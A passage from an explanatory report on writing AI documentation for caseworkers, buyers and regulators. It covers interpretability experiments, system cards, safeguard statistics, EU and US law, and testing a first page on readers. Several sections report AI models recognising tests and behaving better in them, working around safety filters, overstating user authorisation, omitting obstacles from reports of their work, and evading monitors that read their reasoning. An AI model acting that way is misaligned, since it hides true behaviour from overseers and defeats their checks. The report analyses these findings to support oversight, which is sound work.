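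Anthropic uses plainer language in its card for Claude Sonnet 5, reporting that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", with only modest effects on behaviour so far. A team manager could understand most of that but might not know what to do about it. One more sentence would help, such as: "The model may behave somewhat differently in your office than it did in our tests, so check a sample of its real work."

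### What people do when they can see the mechanism

A faithful explanation can still make people's decisions worse. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people, recruited online in the United States, estimated apartment prices with help from a model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used real apartments from New York's Upper West Side, plus one invented apartment. Some people saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see how the model calculated the price, and the other half saw a black box. Another group had no model. The researchers chose the apartments and set up the models so that everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for all but one apartment. Any difference in behaviour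 on the apartments with matching predictions therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. Their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, where following them would have helped.

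The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's workings, including that figure, stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with an unusual layout, people with a model did worse than people without one, and those who could see its workings did worst. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, had similar results.

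The harm seems to depend on how people encounter the information. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a message saying that an apartment was unusual. The message helped people correct the model's mistakes, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment's unusual features. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their guess of what the model would predict.

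These participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to price apartments. A caseworker who knows benefits law might catch more mistakes, but also has less time for each decision and sees far more flags, so it would be risky to assume that expertise solves the problem.

Xuan and colleagues studied what people believe after reading an explanation. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. All four were completely faithful, because the models were simple enough to check. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them.

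| Explanation | Correct on what it showed |
|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes with two facts | 85% |
| Bar chart of each fact's overall importance | 68% |
| "If your glucose had been 150, your result would have been low risk" (a counterfactual) | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanation didn't give them enough information to judge. Even with counterfactuals, the best of the four explanation types, only 39% correctly chose "cannot infer", while random guessing would have scored 33%. The two charts were the easiest to understand but also among the most misleading. For example, a bar chart of overall importance can show that insulin is important to a model's predictions, but not whether more insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk. People who read too much into an explanation were also more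 confident than those who recognised its limits. A document for caseworkers should therefore state the limits next to the explanation, especially if the display looks simple.

Explanations sometimes help. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which interactive explanations gave people a better understanding of a university admissions algorithm, though understanding an algorithm is different from catching its mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested detection by having AI agents investigate a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored. Agents that could read the model's activations found the root cause more often. But these auditors were AIs that could follow up a suspicious reading by questioning the model again. A busy caseworker has much less opportunity to test an explanation before acting on it.

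### An entry for the invented tool

The company behind the invented welfare tool could apply these findings in an entry like this one, in which the test results are also invented:

> When you open a claim, read the file and answer on screen whether you would investigate it before you look at the tool's reasons. The screen then lists the three facts that added most to the score compared with a typical claim, with points for each. These reasons explain the score but are not evidence of an overpayment. Most claims on your list are false alarms, and those come with reasons too. A fact that isn't listed may still have affected the score. We tested the reasons on 1,000 flagged claims by replacing one fact at a time and scoring the claim again. In 120 of them, the first reason listed was not the fact with the largest effect. This happened in 27 of 90 claims from self-employed people, so don't rely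 on the reasons for them. Check the first reason against the original record, such as the payslips for a change in income or the date on the claimant's letter for a late report. If a record is wrong, correct it and press "Score again". Don't subtract the points yourself, because the result can be wrong. A yellow bar means that the tool has data on few claims like this one, so ignore the score and the reasons, and decide from the file.

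The opening instruction and the yellow bar adapt the two changes that removed the harm in the apartment experiments. Both must be in the software before the company can describe them, and answering the first question will add some time to every claim. The office should also check that the changes work for its own staff. It could mix some claims with known errors into a training session and compare how many errors caseworkers catch with and without the reasons on the screen. If they catch more without the reasons, the company should remove them, even if they are faithful.

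## Documenting general-purpose models

The invented welfare tool does one job, so the company behind it can test it on that job and report how often its flags are right. Customers use a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, for jobs as different as writing software, tutoring schoolchildren and summarising benefit claims. The developer can't foresee most of these uses, and a customer is unlikely to find its own task among the published tests.

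### Why the usual format doesn't fit

The model card's sections on intended use, metrics and error rates are designed for developers who know what task the model will perform. The developer of a general-purpose model has to choose test tasks that stand in for its customers' real ones, and choosing different test tasks can reverse the result.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke the rules on sexual content 5.2% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult conversations, compared with 5.6% for its predecessor. OpenAI also forecast what would happen in ordinary use by having the new model write a fresh final answer to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations, then labelling the answers automatically. It estimated that 0.07% of answers would break the rules, up from 0.05%. The new model therefore looks slightly better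 on the hard test but 40% worse in ordinary use. Both results could be right, because they describe different mixes of requests.

A customer whose traffic resembled ChatGPT's could expect about 70 of these violations per 100,000 answers, before any filtering. A benefits office's messages are very different from ChatGPT's, so the office can't use either figure as its base rate.

The document also needs to label every result with the version the developer tested and the safeguards and instructions in place, because the product around a model affects how it behaves. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Anthropic tested the previous version on its own website,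 the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation) improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that builds its own product writes its own system prompt, so it can't count on the same improvement.

### A system card, part by part

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, has seven main parts. The last column of the table suggests who could use each part.

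| Part | Pages | What it covers | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Whether the model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, speed up AI research or cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour | A regulator can compare the findings with the thresholds in Anthropic's own policy |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | How well the model finds and exploits software flaws, and what the safeguards block | A buyer in the security business can prepare for blocked requests |
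| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Responses to harmful requests, child safety, mental health and political bias | A buyer can decide where its product needs extra filters |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, and resistance to instructions hidden in web pages or files | A buyer can limit what the model may open or change |
| Alignment | 49 | Whether the model misleads users, ignores limits or gets around safeguards | A board member can ask who approves the model's actions |
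| Model welfare | 27 | The model's stated preferences and signs of distress | Mainly Anthropic |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, office work and other fields | A buyer can choose a few models to test |

Anthropic released a successor in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the new card, which keeps the same order for at least the first five parts.

The most useful capability findings lead directly to a safeguard. Anthropic judged that the September model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It therefore kept the biological safeguards from the previous version of Fable. A regulator who reads this knows that the release depends on those safeguards and can ask for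 evidence that they work.

The behaviour findings are harder to use. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A board member can't tell from this rate alone whether it happened five times or five thousand, because the count depends on how many outputs were monitored. The buyer has a clearer response, which is to enforce permissions in software that the model can't change.

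Sometimes the release decision depends on an earlier document. In July, Anthropic argued that its new model, Claude Opus 5, was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. By September it had raised its assessment of the risk from its models to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A board that had approved Opus 5 based on the July card would have needed to know that the risk assessment behind it had changed. A card that relies on an earlier assessment should therefore name it, and the developer should tell customers when it revises that assessment.

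### How long the cards are

Anthropic's September card has about 210 pages, and its June card for Claude Fable 5 has 319. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 has about 80, with more than half devoted to severe risks and the safeguards against them, and no section on model welfare. About 17 pages cover alignment, including how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has about 50 pages on that subject. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google published a short model card and put its tests for severe risks in a separate report.

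In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or more than two hours of reading at 240 words a minute. Reading several cards doesn't make it easy to choose between models, because companies run different tests or run the same test with different tools and settings. Many models also score close to the maximum on older tests, so small differences in their scores mean little.

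OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know. One is that the models went beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. A buyer could act on that point without reading the other 80 pages. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also published a separate safety overview that directs readers to the full card.

### What each safeguard catches

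A general-purpose model usually comes with several safeguards, and the buyer needs to know what would happen if one failed. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 includes enough figures to work this out.

The image generator has two main checks. A prompt check can refuse a request before the model generates anything. An image check examines the generator's inputs and the finished image, and can block either. OpenAI tested both checks on requests it wrote to provoke violations, and an automated grader judged which of the resulting images broke the rules. The table shows the results for the ordinary mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools before it draws. The "both checks" row comes from a calculation.

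| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

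In ordinary mode, one check caught 598 images and the other caught 529. The total of 1,127 exceeds the 685 images there were to catch because it counts images caught by both checks twice. Together the checks caught 658 different images, so the number caught by both is 1,127 − 658 = 469.

Multiplying two checks' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if the checks fail independently. In ordinary mode, the image check missed 12.7% of violations and the prompt check missed 22.8%. Multiplying these gives 2.9%, or about 20 images, but the checks together missed 27 because they tended to miss the same images. The prompt check caught 77% of all violations, but only 69% (60 of 87) of those the image check missed. In thinking mode, multiplying gives 56 misses, close to the actual 58. A buyer can't know in advance how much two checks overlap, so the developer should report the combined result.

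Misses in ordinary mode would rise from 27 to 87 without the prompt check and to 156 without the image check. A buyer whose product used only one of the checks would need the figures for that check, because the 96.1% wouldn't apply.

The model's own training is another safeguard. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into acceptable images, so it produces fewer violations. This offsets the checks' higher miss rate in that mode, and the two modes have almost the same safe output rate. In ordinary mode, 22.0% of images broke the rules and the checks missed 3.9% of those, so 0.87% of all images were violations that got through. In thinking mode, the figures were 6.7% and 12.5%, which gives 0.84%. But thinking mode depends more on the model's training. If an update made it produce violations as often as ordinary mode does, and the checks still missed 12.5%, the share getting through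 would more than triple, to about 2.75%. A buyer who uses thinking mode should therefore ask for new results after each model update, even if the filters stay the same.

The card leaves out how often the checks block harmless images, which a design studio would want to know before buying the service. OpenAI tested a separate monitor for biological hazards on 772 images but reports only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text monitors. In one confusing sentence, OpenAI also describes the 22.0% as "blocking", although it is the share of images that broke the rules.

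An outside test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows why developers should report each safeguard separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how versions of the model responded to requests for help in evading biological security screening. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused, so the model's own training was contributing very little. Testing only the complete product would have missed this problem, because every version refused when all the safeguards were on. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

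### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Board members and regulators also need to know why a developer considers a model safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that the developer didn't intend, is low. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Numbering the claims is good practice because a reviewer can accept one and reject another.

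Three staff members at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

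The difference matters to a board because good alignment might keep the risk low as models improve, while limited capability would not. If METR's reasoning is right, the conclusion is only as reliable as the latest capability tests, so the board should ask for a new assessment before it approves a stronger model.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have overestimated the monitoring. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

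METR found a similar problem with the report's section on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 overall as plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with these figures, but it would have been equally consistent with a speed-up of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

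Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. A document that withholds evidence should at least state that it does so, whether its findings depend on that evidence, what kind of evidence it is, and the name of an independent reviewer who has seen it.

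Even full access might not settle the question. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. Anthropic's numbered claims partly meet this standard, but terms like "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are hard to prove wrong.

### When a model recognises a test

Behaviour tests can mislead if a model can distinguish them from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, but had about the same results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time.

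Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 400 out of 1,000 tests, it will misbehave in 2% of the other 600, or 12, and the developer will report a rate of 1.2%. Suppose the next version recognises 900 tests but is otherwise the same. It will misbehave in 2 of the other 100, and the reported rate will fall to 0.2%. The new version will seem six times safer, although it misbehaves just as often in real use.

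The score could stay the same while the model's behaviour in real use got worse. If the next version recognised 900 of the 1,000 tests and still misbehaved in 12, all among the 100 it didn't recognise, that would suggest a rate of 12% in real use. OpenAI's finding doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has changed this much, and a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. But a reader can't interpret the score without knowing how often the model recognised the tests and whether it behaved differently when it did.

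The developer should report both, and explain how it looked for recognition. It can split the results into tests that the model seemed to recognise and tests that it didn't, although the second group may include some that it recognised without leaving any sign. Evidence from real use helps too. An entry for a general-purpose model might read as follows, with invented figures:

> In about 4 out of 10 behaviour tests, the model showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. The true figure may be higher, because we can only count cases where it left a sign. It followed instructions more carefully in those cases, so we expect more problems in real use than our results suggest. We advise against using these results alone to decide what the model may do without approval, and we recommend checking a random sample of its real work every week.

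Monitoring during real use has limits as well. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model works with tools. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A public document should state what the monitors check, whether a person reviews their alerts, and what kinds of behaviour they may miss. The developer can share the technical details only with vetted reviewers, since a buyer doesn't need them to decide that important actions require a person's approval.

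### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare the information in Annex XI, which regulators may ask for, and to give the information in Annex XII to companies that build the model into their own systems. The EU's Code of Practice for these models includes a form that covers both annexes. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risk.

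| Rule | Main readers | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training, data, computing power and energy use; for models with systemic risk, also evaluations and adversarial testing | In application since August 2025, with Commission enforcement powers since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
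| Annex XII | Companies that build on the model | Intended tasks, technical requirements, formats, licence and training data | Same dates as Annex XI |
| Code of Practice form | The readers of both annexes | The items from both lists, marked to show who receives each | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
| SB 53 | The public and California officials | Large developers' plans for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
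| RAISE Act | The public and New York officials | Large developers' safety plans, and reports of serious incidents | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |

Federal law could still override the state rules. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that would pre-empt significant parts of state law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Annex XII of the AI Act matters most to the people in this chain who have to explain a system to its overseers, but it omits much of what they need. It requires providers to document the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data, but not test results, error rates or known failures. Article 53 requires the documentation to give companies that build on the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, so a provider that documented only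 the items in the annex could fail to comply with the article. Neither the article nor the annex requires the provider to send anything to the deployer, such as a benefits office that buys the finished product.

### From a system card to instructions for staff

Suppose the company behind the invented welfare tool adds a feature that summarises claimants' files, and builds it on GPT-6.2 Astra. The company has to turn OpenAI's card into something caseworkers can use. For each finding in the card, it can ask what might go wrong in a summary, fix what it can in the software, and explain the rest to staff.

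| OpenAI's finding | What the company does | What it tells the office |
|---|---|---|
| The model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work | Has its own software list the files that the model opened | Caseworkers should compare the list with the files on the claim |
| The model shows more signs of recognising tests | Tests the feature on real claims and keeps checking summaries after launch | The team manager should compare a random sample of summaries with the files each month |
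| OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests | Checks whether the model refuses to summarise files that mention violence or abuse | Caseworkers should read the file themselves if no summary appears, and report it |
| The model reaches the highest level on OpenAI's scale for cybersecurity capability | Prevents the feature from running code or changing records | The compliance officer should confirm that these limits are in place |

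The company also has to run tests that OpenAI couldn't, because the card has no error rate for summaries of benefit claims. Suppose it compares 300 summaries with the original files and finds no serious omission. That still leaves room for a true rate of about 1%, by a standard rule that divides 3 by the number of cases checked. With 10,000 claims a month, 1% would be 100 bad summaries. The company could then write this for the caseworkers, with the invented results included:

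> A language model wrote this summary from the files listed beside it. Check that the list includes every file on the claim, because the summary may not mention a file that the model couldn't open. We compared 300 summaries with the original files and found no serious omissions, but as many as 1 in 100 could still have one. Read the original files before you stop or reduce a payment. If no summary appears, read the files yourself and tell your team manager.

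This is much more useful to a caseworker than the card, but it leaves out which version of the model OpenAI tested and how difficult the tests were. That is acceptable as long as the company keeps those details for the team manager and the compliance officer. Understating uncertainty is more dangerous. OpenAI's "more likely to omit known obstacles" could easily become "may occasionally omit information" in the company's draft and "summaries are generally complete" in the office's training slides. Each writer would have changed only a few words, but the caseworkers would stop checking the list of files.

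A company that copies results from a developer's card can also miss later corrections. Two days after publishing its June card, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had the name Mythos instead of Fable. A company that copied results from the first version could have attributed them to a product with different safeguards. Companies should record which version of the card they used for each statement, so they can find what to change when the developer issues a correction or releases a new model.

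## Laying out the document and testing it on its readers

The passages drafted so far for the invented welfare tool would fill several pages, and a caseworker with 40 flags to clear is unlikely to read them all. The usual solution is to layer the document, starting with one page that readers can act on, followed by a fuller account and then the technical file. The writer then has to test whether people who read the first page make better decisions.

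### What goes on each layer

In the invented example, the first page would tell a caseworker how to handle a flag. The fuller account would give the team manager and the compliance officer results at several thresholds, error rates for each group, the normal range of weekly flags, and the steps for stopping the tool. The technical file, mainly for the authorities, would hold the rest.

A warning can end up on a layer that the person who needs it never opens, so someone who stops after the first page should still be able to act safely. The invented tool scores people with irregular hours too high, so the caseworker's page has to include a warning about this. The cause and size of the error can go in the fuller account.

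The summary page should include only what readers need to make their decisions and leave out most of the document, unlike an executive summary, which shortens every part. Each statement should point to the passage that supports it, so that readers can check it and the company can find both places when a fact changes.

### The UK's two tiers

Public bodies in the United Kingdom publish information about their algorithmic tools in an official layered format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for other central public bodies that serve the public directly. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that interact directly with the public, such as chatbots. The government had published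 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

Each record has two tiers. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) describes Tier 1 as a single sheet for the general public, written in clear, simple language. Tier 2 fills eight more sheets and is for specialists such as journalists, researchers and other public bodies. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), recommends no more than a couple of sentences for each answer in Tier 1. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

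During the pilot, the public could see only Tier 1 and had to request Tier 2. The government now publishes both by default (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*). The tiers therefore now determine only what people see first.

Research on what the public wanted helped shape this format. For BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), 32 people completed several weeks of online discussions about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. They thought all the information should be available somewhere, but expected to look at it only if they had a problem. They wanted the first layer to describe the algorithm and its purpose and to give them a way to ask questions. They thought information about human oversight and risks could go in the second layer.

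That order suits a member of the public, but a caseworker first needs to know the risks and how to override the tool. Neither tier is written for the official who reviews flagged cases, so a company that copied Tier 1 for staff would put the wrong facts on the first page.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published its *Universal Credit Advances Model* record in December 2025. It covers a model that checks requests for advance benefit payments for signs of fraud. Tier 1 clearly explains what an advance is, but then calls the model a "supervised machine learning classifier", which few claimants will understand. A claimant who read only Tier 1 wouldn't learn that a DWP employee decides on every request the model flags, or that claimants can appeal, because those facts are in Tier 2.

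In Tier 2, DWP withheld the answers to 17 questions, including the model's name and how often the department uses it. It cited the law enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and the official guidance warns that too much detail could help people avoid fraud checks. DWP reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection, but the record doesn't give the rate for random selection, so a reader can't tell whether most flags are right.

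Registers could also do more for technical readers. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) suggest letting agencies attach a model card to an entry. They found no field for one in either the Dutch national standard or a standard shared by European cities. They also cite a 2024 study in which Dutch oversight authorities and watchdog groups found register entries of limited use. The UK's Government Digital Service said in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) that it would assess whether existing records achieve their original aims.

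### A first page for the invented tool

The company behind the invented welfare tool could give caseworkers this page, which uses the facts and figures made up earlier and adds a few more:

> **What to do with a flagged claim**
>
> This page is for caseworkers using version 4 of the tool. We last checked it on 1 December 2026.
>
> A flag means an investigation might find an overpayment. It doesn't mean fraud. Expect about 14 in every 100 flags to be right.
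>
> 1. Read the file, including letters and phone notes, which the tool doesn't have access to. The tool's payment records can be a month old.
> 2. Answer on screen whether you would investigate. You will then see the tool's reasons.
> 3. Check the first reason against the original record. If the record is wrong, correct it and press "Score again".
> 4. Investigate only if something in the file gives you grounds to. An investigation holds up the payment for several weeks.
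> 5. Otherwise, press "Clear". You don't need anyone's approval or a written reason.
>
> **Take extra care with:**
>
> - people with irregular hours, whose scores are often too high (check their payslips)
> - self-employed people, because the tool's data includes few claims like theirs
> - any claim with a yellow bar (ignore the score and the reasons)
> - all claims in the first weeks after the January update
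>
> **Tell your team manager the same day if** several flags seem to share the same mistake, or a claim you cleared comes back. Your manager can stop the tool.
>
> The full account explains how we tested the tool and where these figures come from.

The steps follow the order of the work, so a caseworker can keep the page beside the screen. The page leaves out recall, the threshold and the type of model because none of them would change what a caseworker does with a flag. The team manager needs a different first page, starting with the normal range of weekly flags and the steps for stopping the tool.

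### What studies with real readers measured

Even people who work with data can read a model card and not learn what the model does. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The analysts explored an ordinary model card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half couldn't correctly explain what the model did, and one mistook its training data for the model. Three of those who explained it correctly weren't confident in their answer.

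The analysts then tried an interactive card that let them enter their own sentences and see how well the model performed for different groups. Crisan and colleagues had designed it after interviewing ten experts, who all doubted that non-experts would understand the ordinary card or know how to act on it. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand. But they all saw it second, after a demonstration, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

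Much of what helped the analysts would also work on a printed card, including definitions, warnings about small samples, and a prominent statement of the model's purpose. The advice on unintended uses remained hard to apply even on the interactive card, and one analyst wondered how they would know whether a use was unintended.

Hugging Face's *User Studies* found much less enthusiasm for an interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, one of Crisan's co-authors. The company, which hosts AI models, surveyed eight people, including engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. Most found the interactive card overwhelming but a short ordinary card concise and readable. Eight people are too few to be conclusive, but a benefits office has little reason to pay for an interactive card before trying a clear page.

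The largest of these studies, *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), compared a short card with a full report. Sketches by 12 people in three focus groups shaped the card, which lists an AI system's benefits, risks and safeguards. A QR code links to the full report, so the card works as the top layer of a longer document.

They then recruited 235 people in the United States. Each read the card for one hypothetical supermarket system and the report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system, and two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

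| Readers | Email quality: report | Email quality: card | Average time: report | Average time: card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card helped people write a better-argued email in less time. The study does not show whether it helped them make a better decision, because participants could support or oppose either system and neither answer was wrong. The scoring may also have favoured the card, because raters gave high marks to emails that covered risks, data, benefits and safeguards. These are roughly the card's headings, so participants could have scored well by working through them in order. Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complicated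 decision.

Layout can also affect what people think their job is. The 12 participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* had all graded students' work before, and one said the format of the answers had drawn them back into grading when they were supposed to be overseeing the AI. When they designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers. All four sorted or grouped the answers so that an overseer could choose which to check. These were paper designs, and nobody tested whether they led people to catch more errors.

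| Study | Readers | Understanding | Preference | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BritainThinks | 32 members of the public | Only their own ratings of how well they followed the research | Yes | No |
| Crisan and colleagues | 10 experts and 20 analysts | Yes, by asking the analysts what the model did | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | 8 people, mostly in technology jobs | No | Yes | No |
| Bogucka and colleagues | 12 in focus groups, 235 online | Indirectly, through the quality of the emails | Yes | Yes, but with no right answer |
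| *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* | 12 experienced graders | No | Yes | People checked grades, but the researchers didn't measure how well |

None of these studies shows that a document helps people catch an AI system's mistakes. The apartment-price experiments did measure decisions, but their participants saw a model's workings and had no document to read.

### Testing the draft

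The company can start by asking eight caseworkers to read the page and explain in their own words what a flag means and what they would do next. If a third of all caseworkers would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one of the eight does so is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96%. For a mistake that only one in ten would make, the chance is 57%. A check this small will therefore probably find the common misunderstandings, which the company should fix before it runs a larger test.

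The larger test needs scenarios in which the right action follows from the page and the claimant's file. In some of them the tool has to be wrong, or readers could do well by accepting every flag. These are examples for the invented tool:

| What the file shows | Right action | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The hours are irregular, and the payslips match the income the claimant reported | Clear | Whether the reader checks the payslips before trusting a high score |
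| The hours are irregular, and one payslip shows pay the claimant never reported | Investigate | Whether the reader takes the warning about irregular hours too far |
| A letter reports the change that the tool treats as missing | Clear | Whether the reader knows that the tool can't see letters |
| The score is only 71, but the file shows a second job that the claimant didn't report | Investigate | Whether the reader dismisses a flag because the score is low |
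| Three claims in a row contain the same wrong payment | Clear, and tell the team manager | Whether the reader recognises a fault |

Two experienced caseworkers should independently decide the right action for each scenario, without seeing the scores. If they disagree, the scenario is too ambiguous to use.

The company then randomly divides a new set of caseworkers into two groups. One group gets the page, and the other gets whatever staff receive now. Everyone judges the same claims under their usual time pressure, because a test with unlimited time would show only that people can follow the page when they aren't busy.

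Readers can miss an error by accepting a wrong flag, or make a needless override by clearing a right one. The company has to count these mistakes separately because a page can reduce one and increase the other. For example, caseworkers who learn that only 14 flags in 100 are right might start clearing nearly every flag. They would accept almost no wrong flags, but they would let overpayments through.

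Suppose each caseworker judges 20 claims, and the tool is wrong about ten of them. The results in the table are invented. The last two rows apply the error rates to the office's real list, where about 86 of every 100 flags are wrong.

| | Without the page | With the page |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors, as a share of wrong flags | 40% | 25% |
| Needless overrides, as a share of right flags | 10% | 20% |
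| All mistakes in the test | 25% | 22.5% |
| Needless investigations per 100 real flags | 34.4 | 21.5 |
| Overpayments cleared per 100 real flags | 1.4 | 2.8 |

For every 100 real flags, the page prevents about 13 needless investigations but lets through 1.4 more overpayments, though it seems to make little difference when all mistakes are counted together. The office would benefit overall unless a missed overpayment cost more than about nine times as much as a needless investigation. The company could also try to reduce the number of missed overpayments without losing the benefit, perhaps by adding an example of a correct flag.

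The estimates for the real list are probably too favourable, because every wrong flag in the test had a clue in the file and many real wrong flags won't.

### How many readers the test needs

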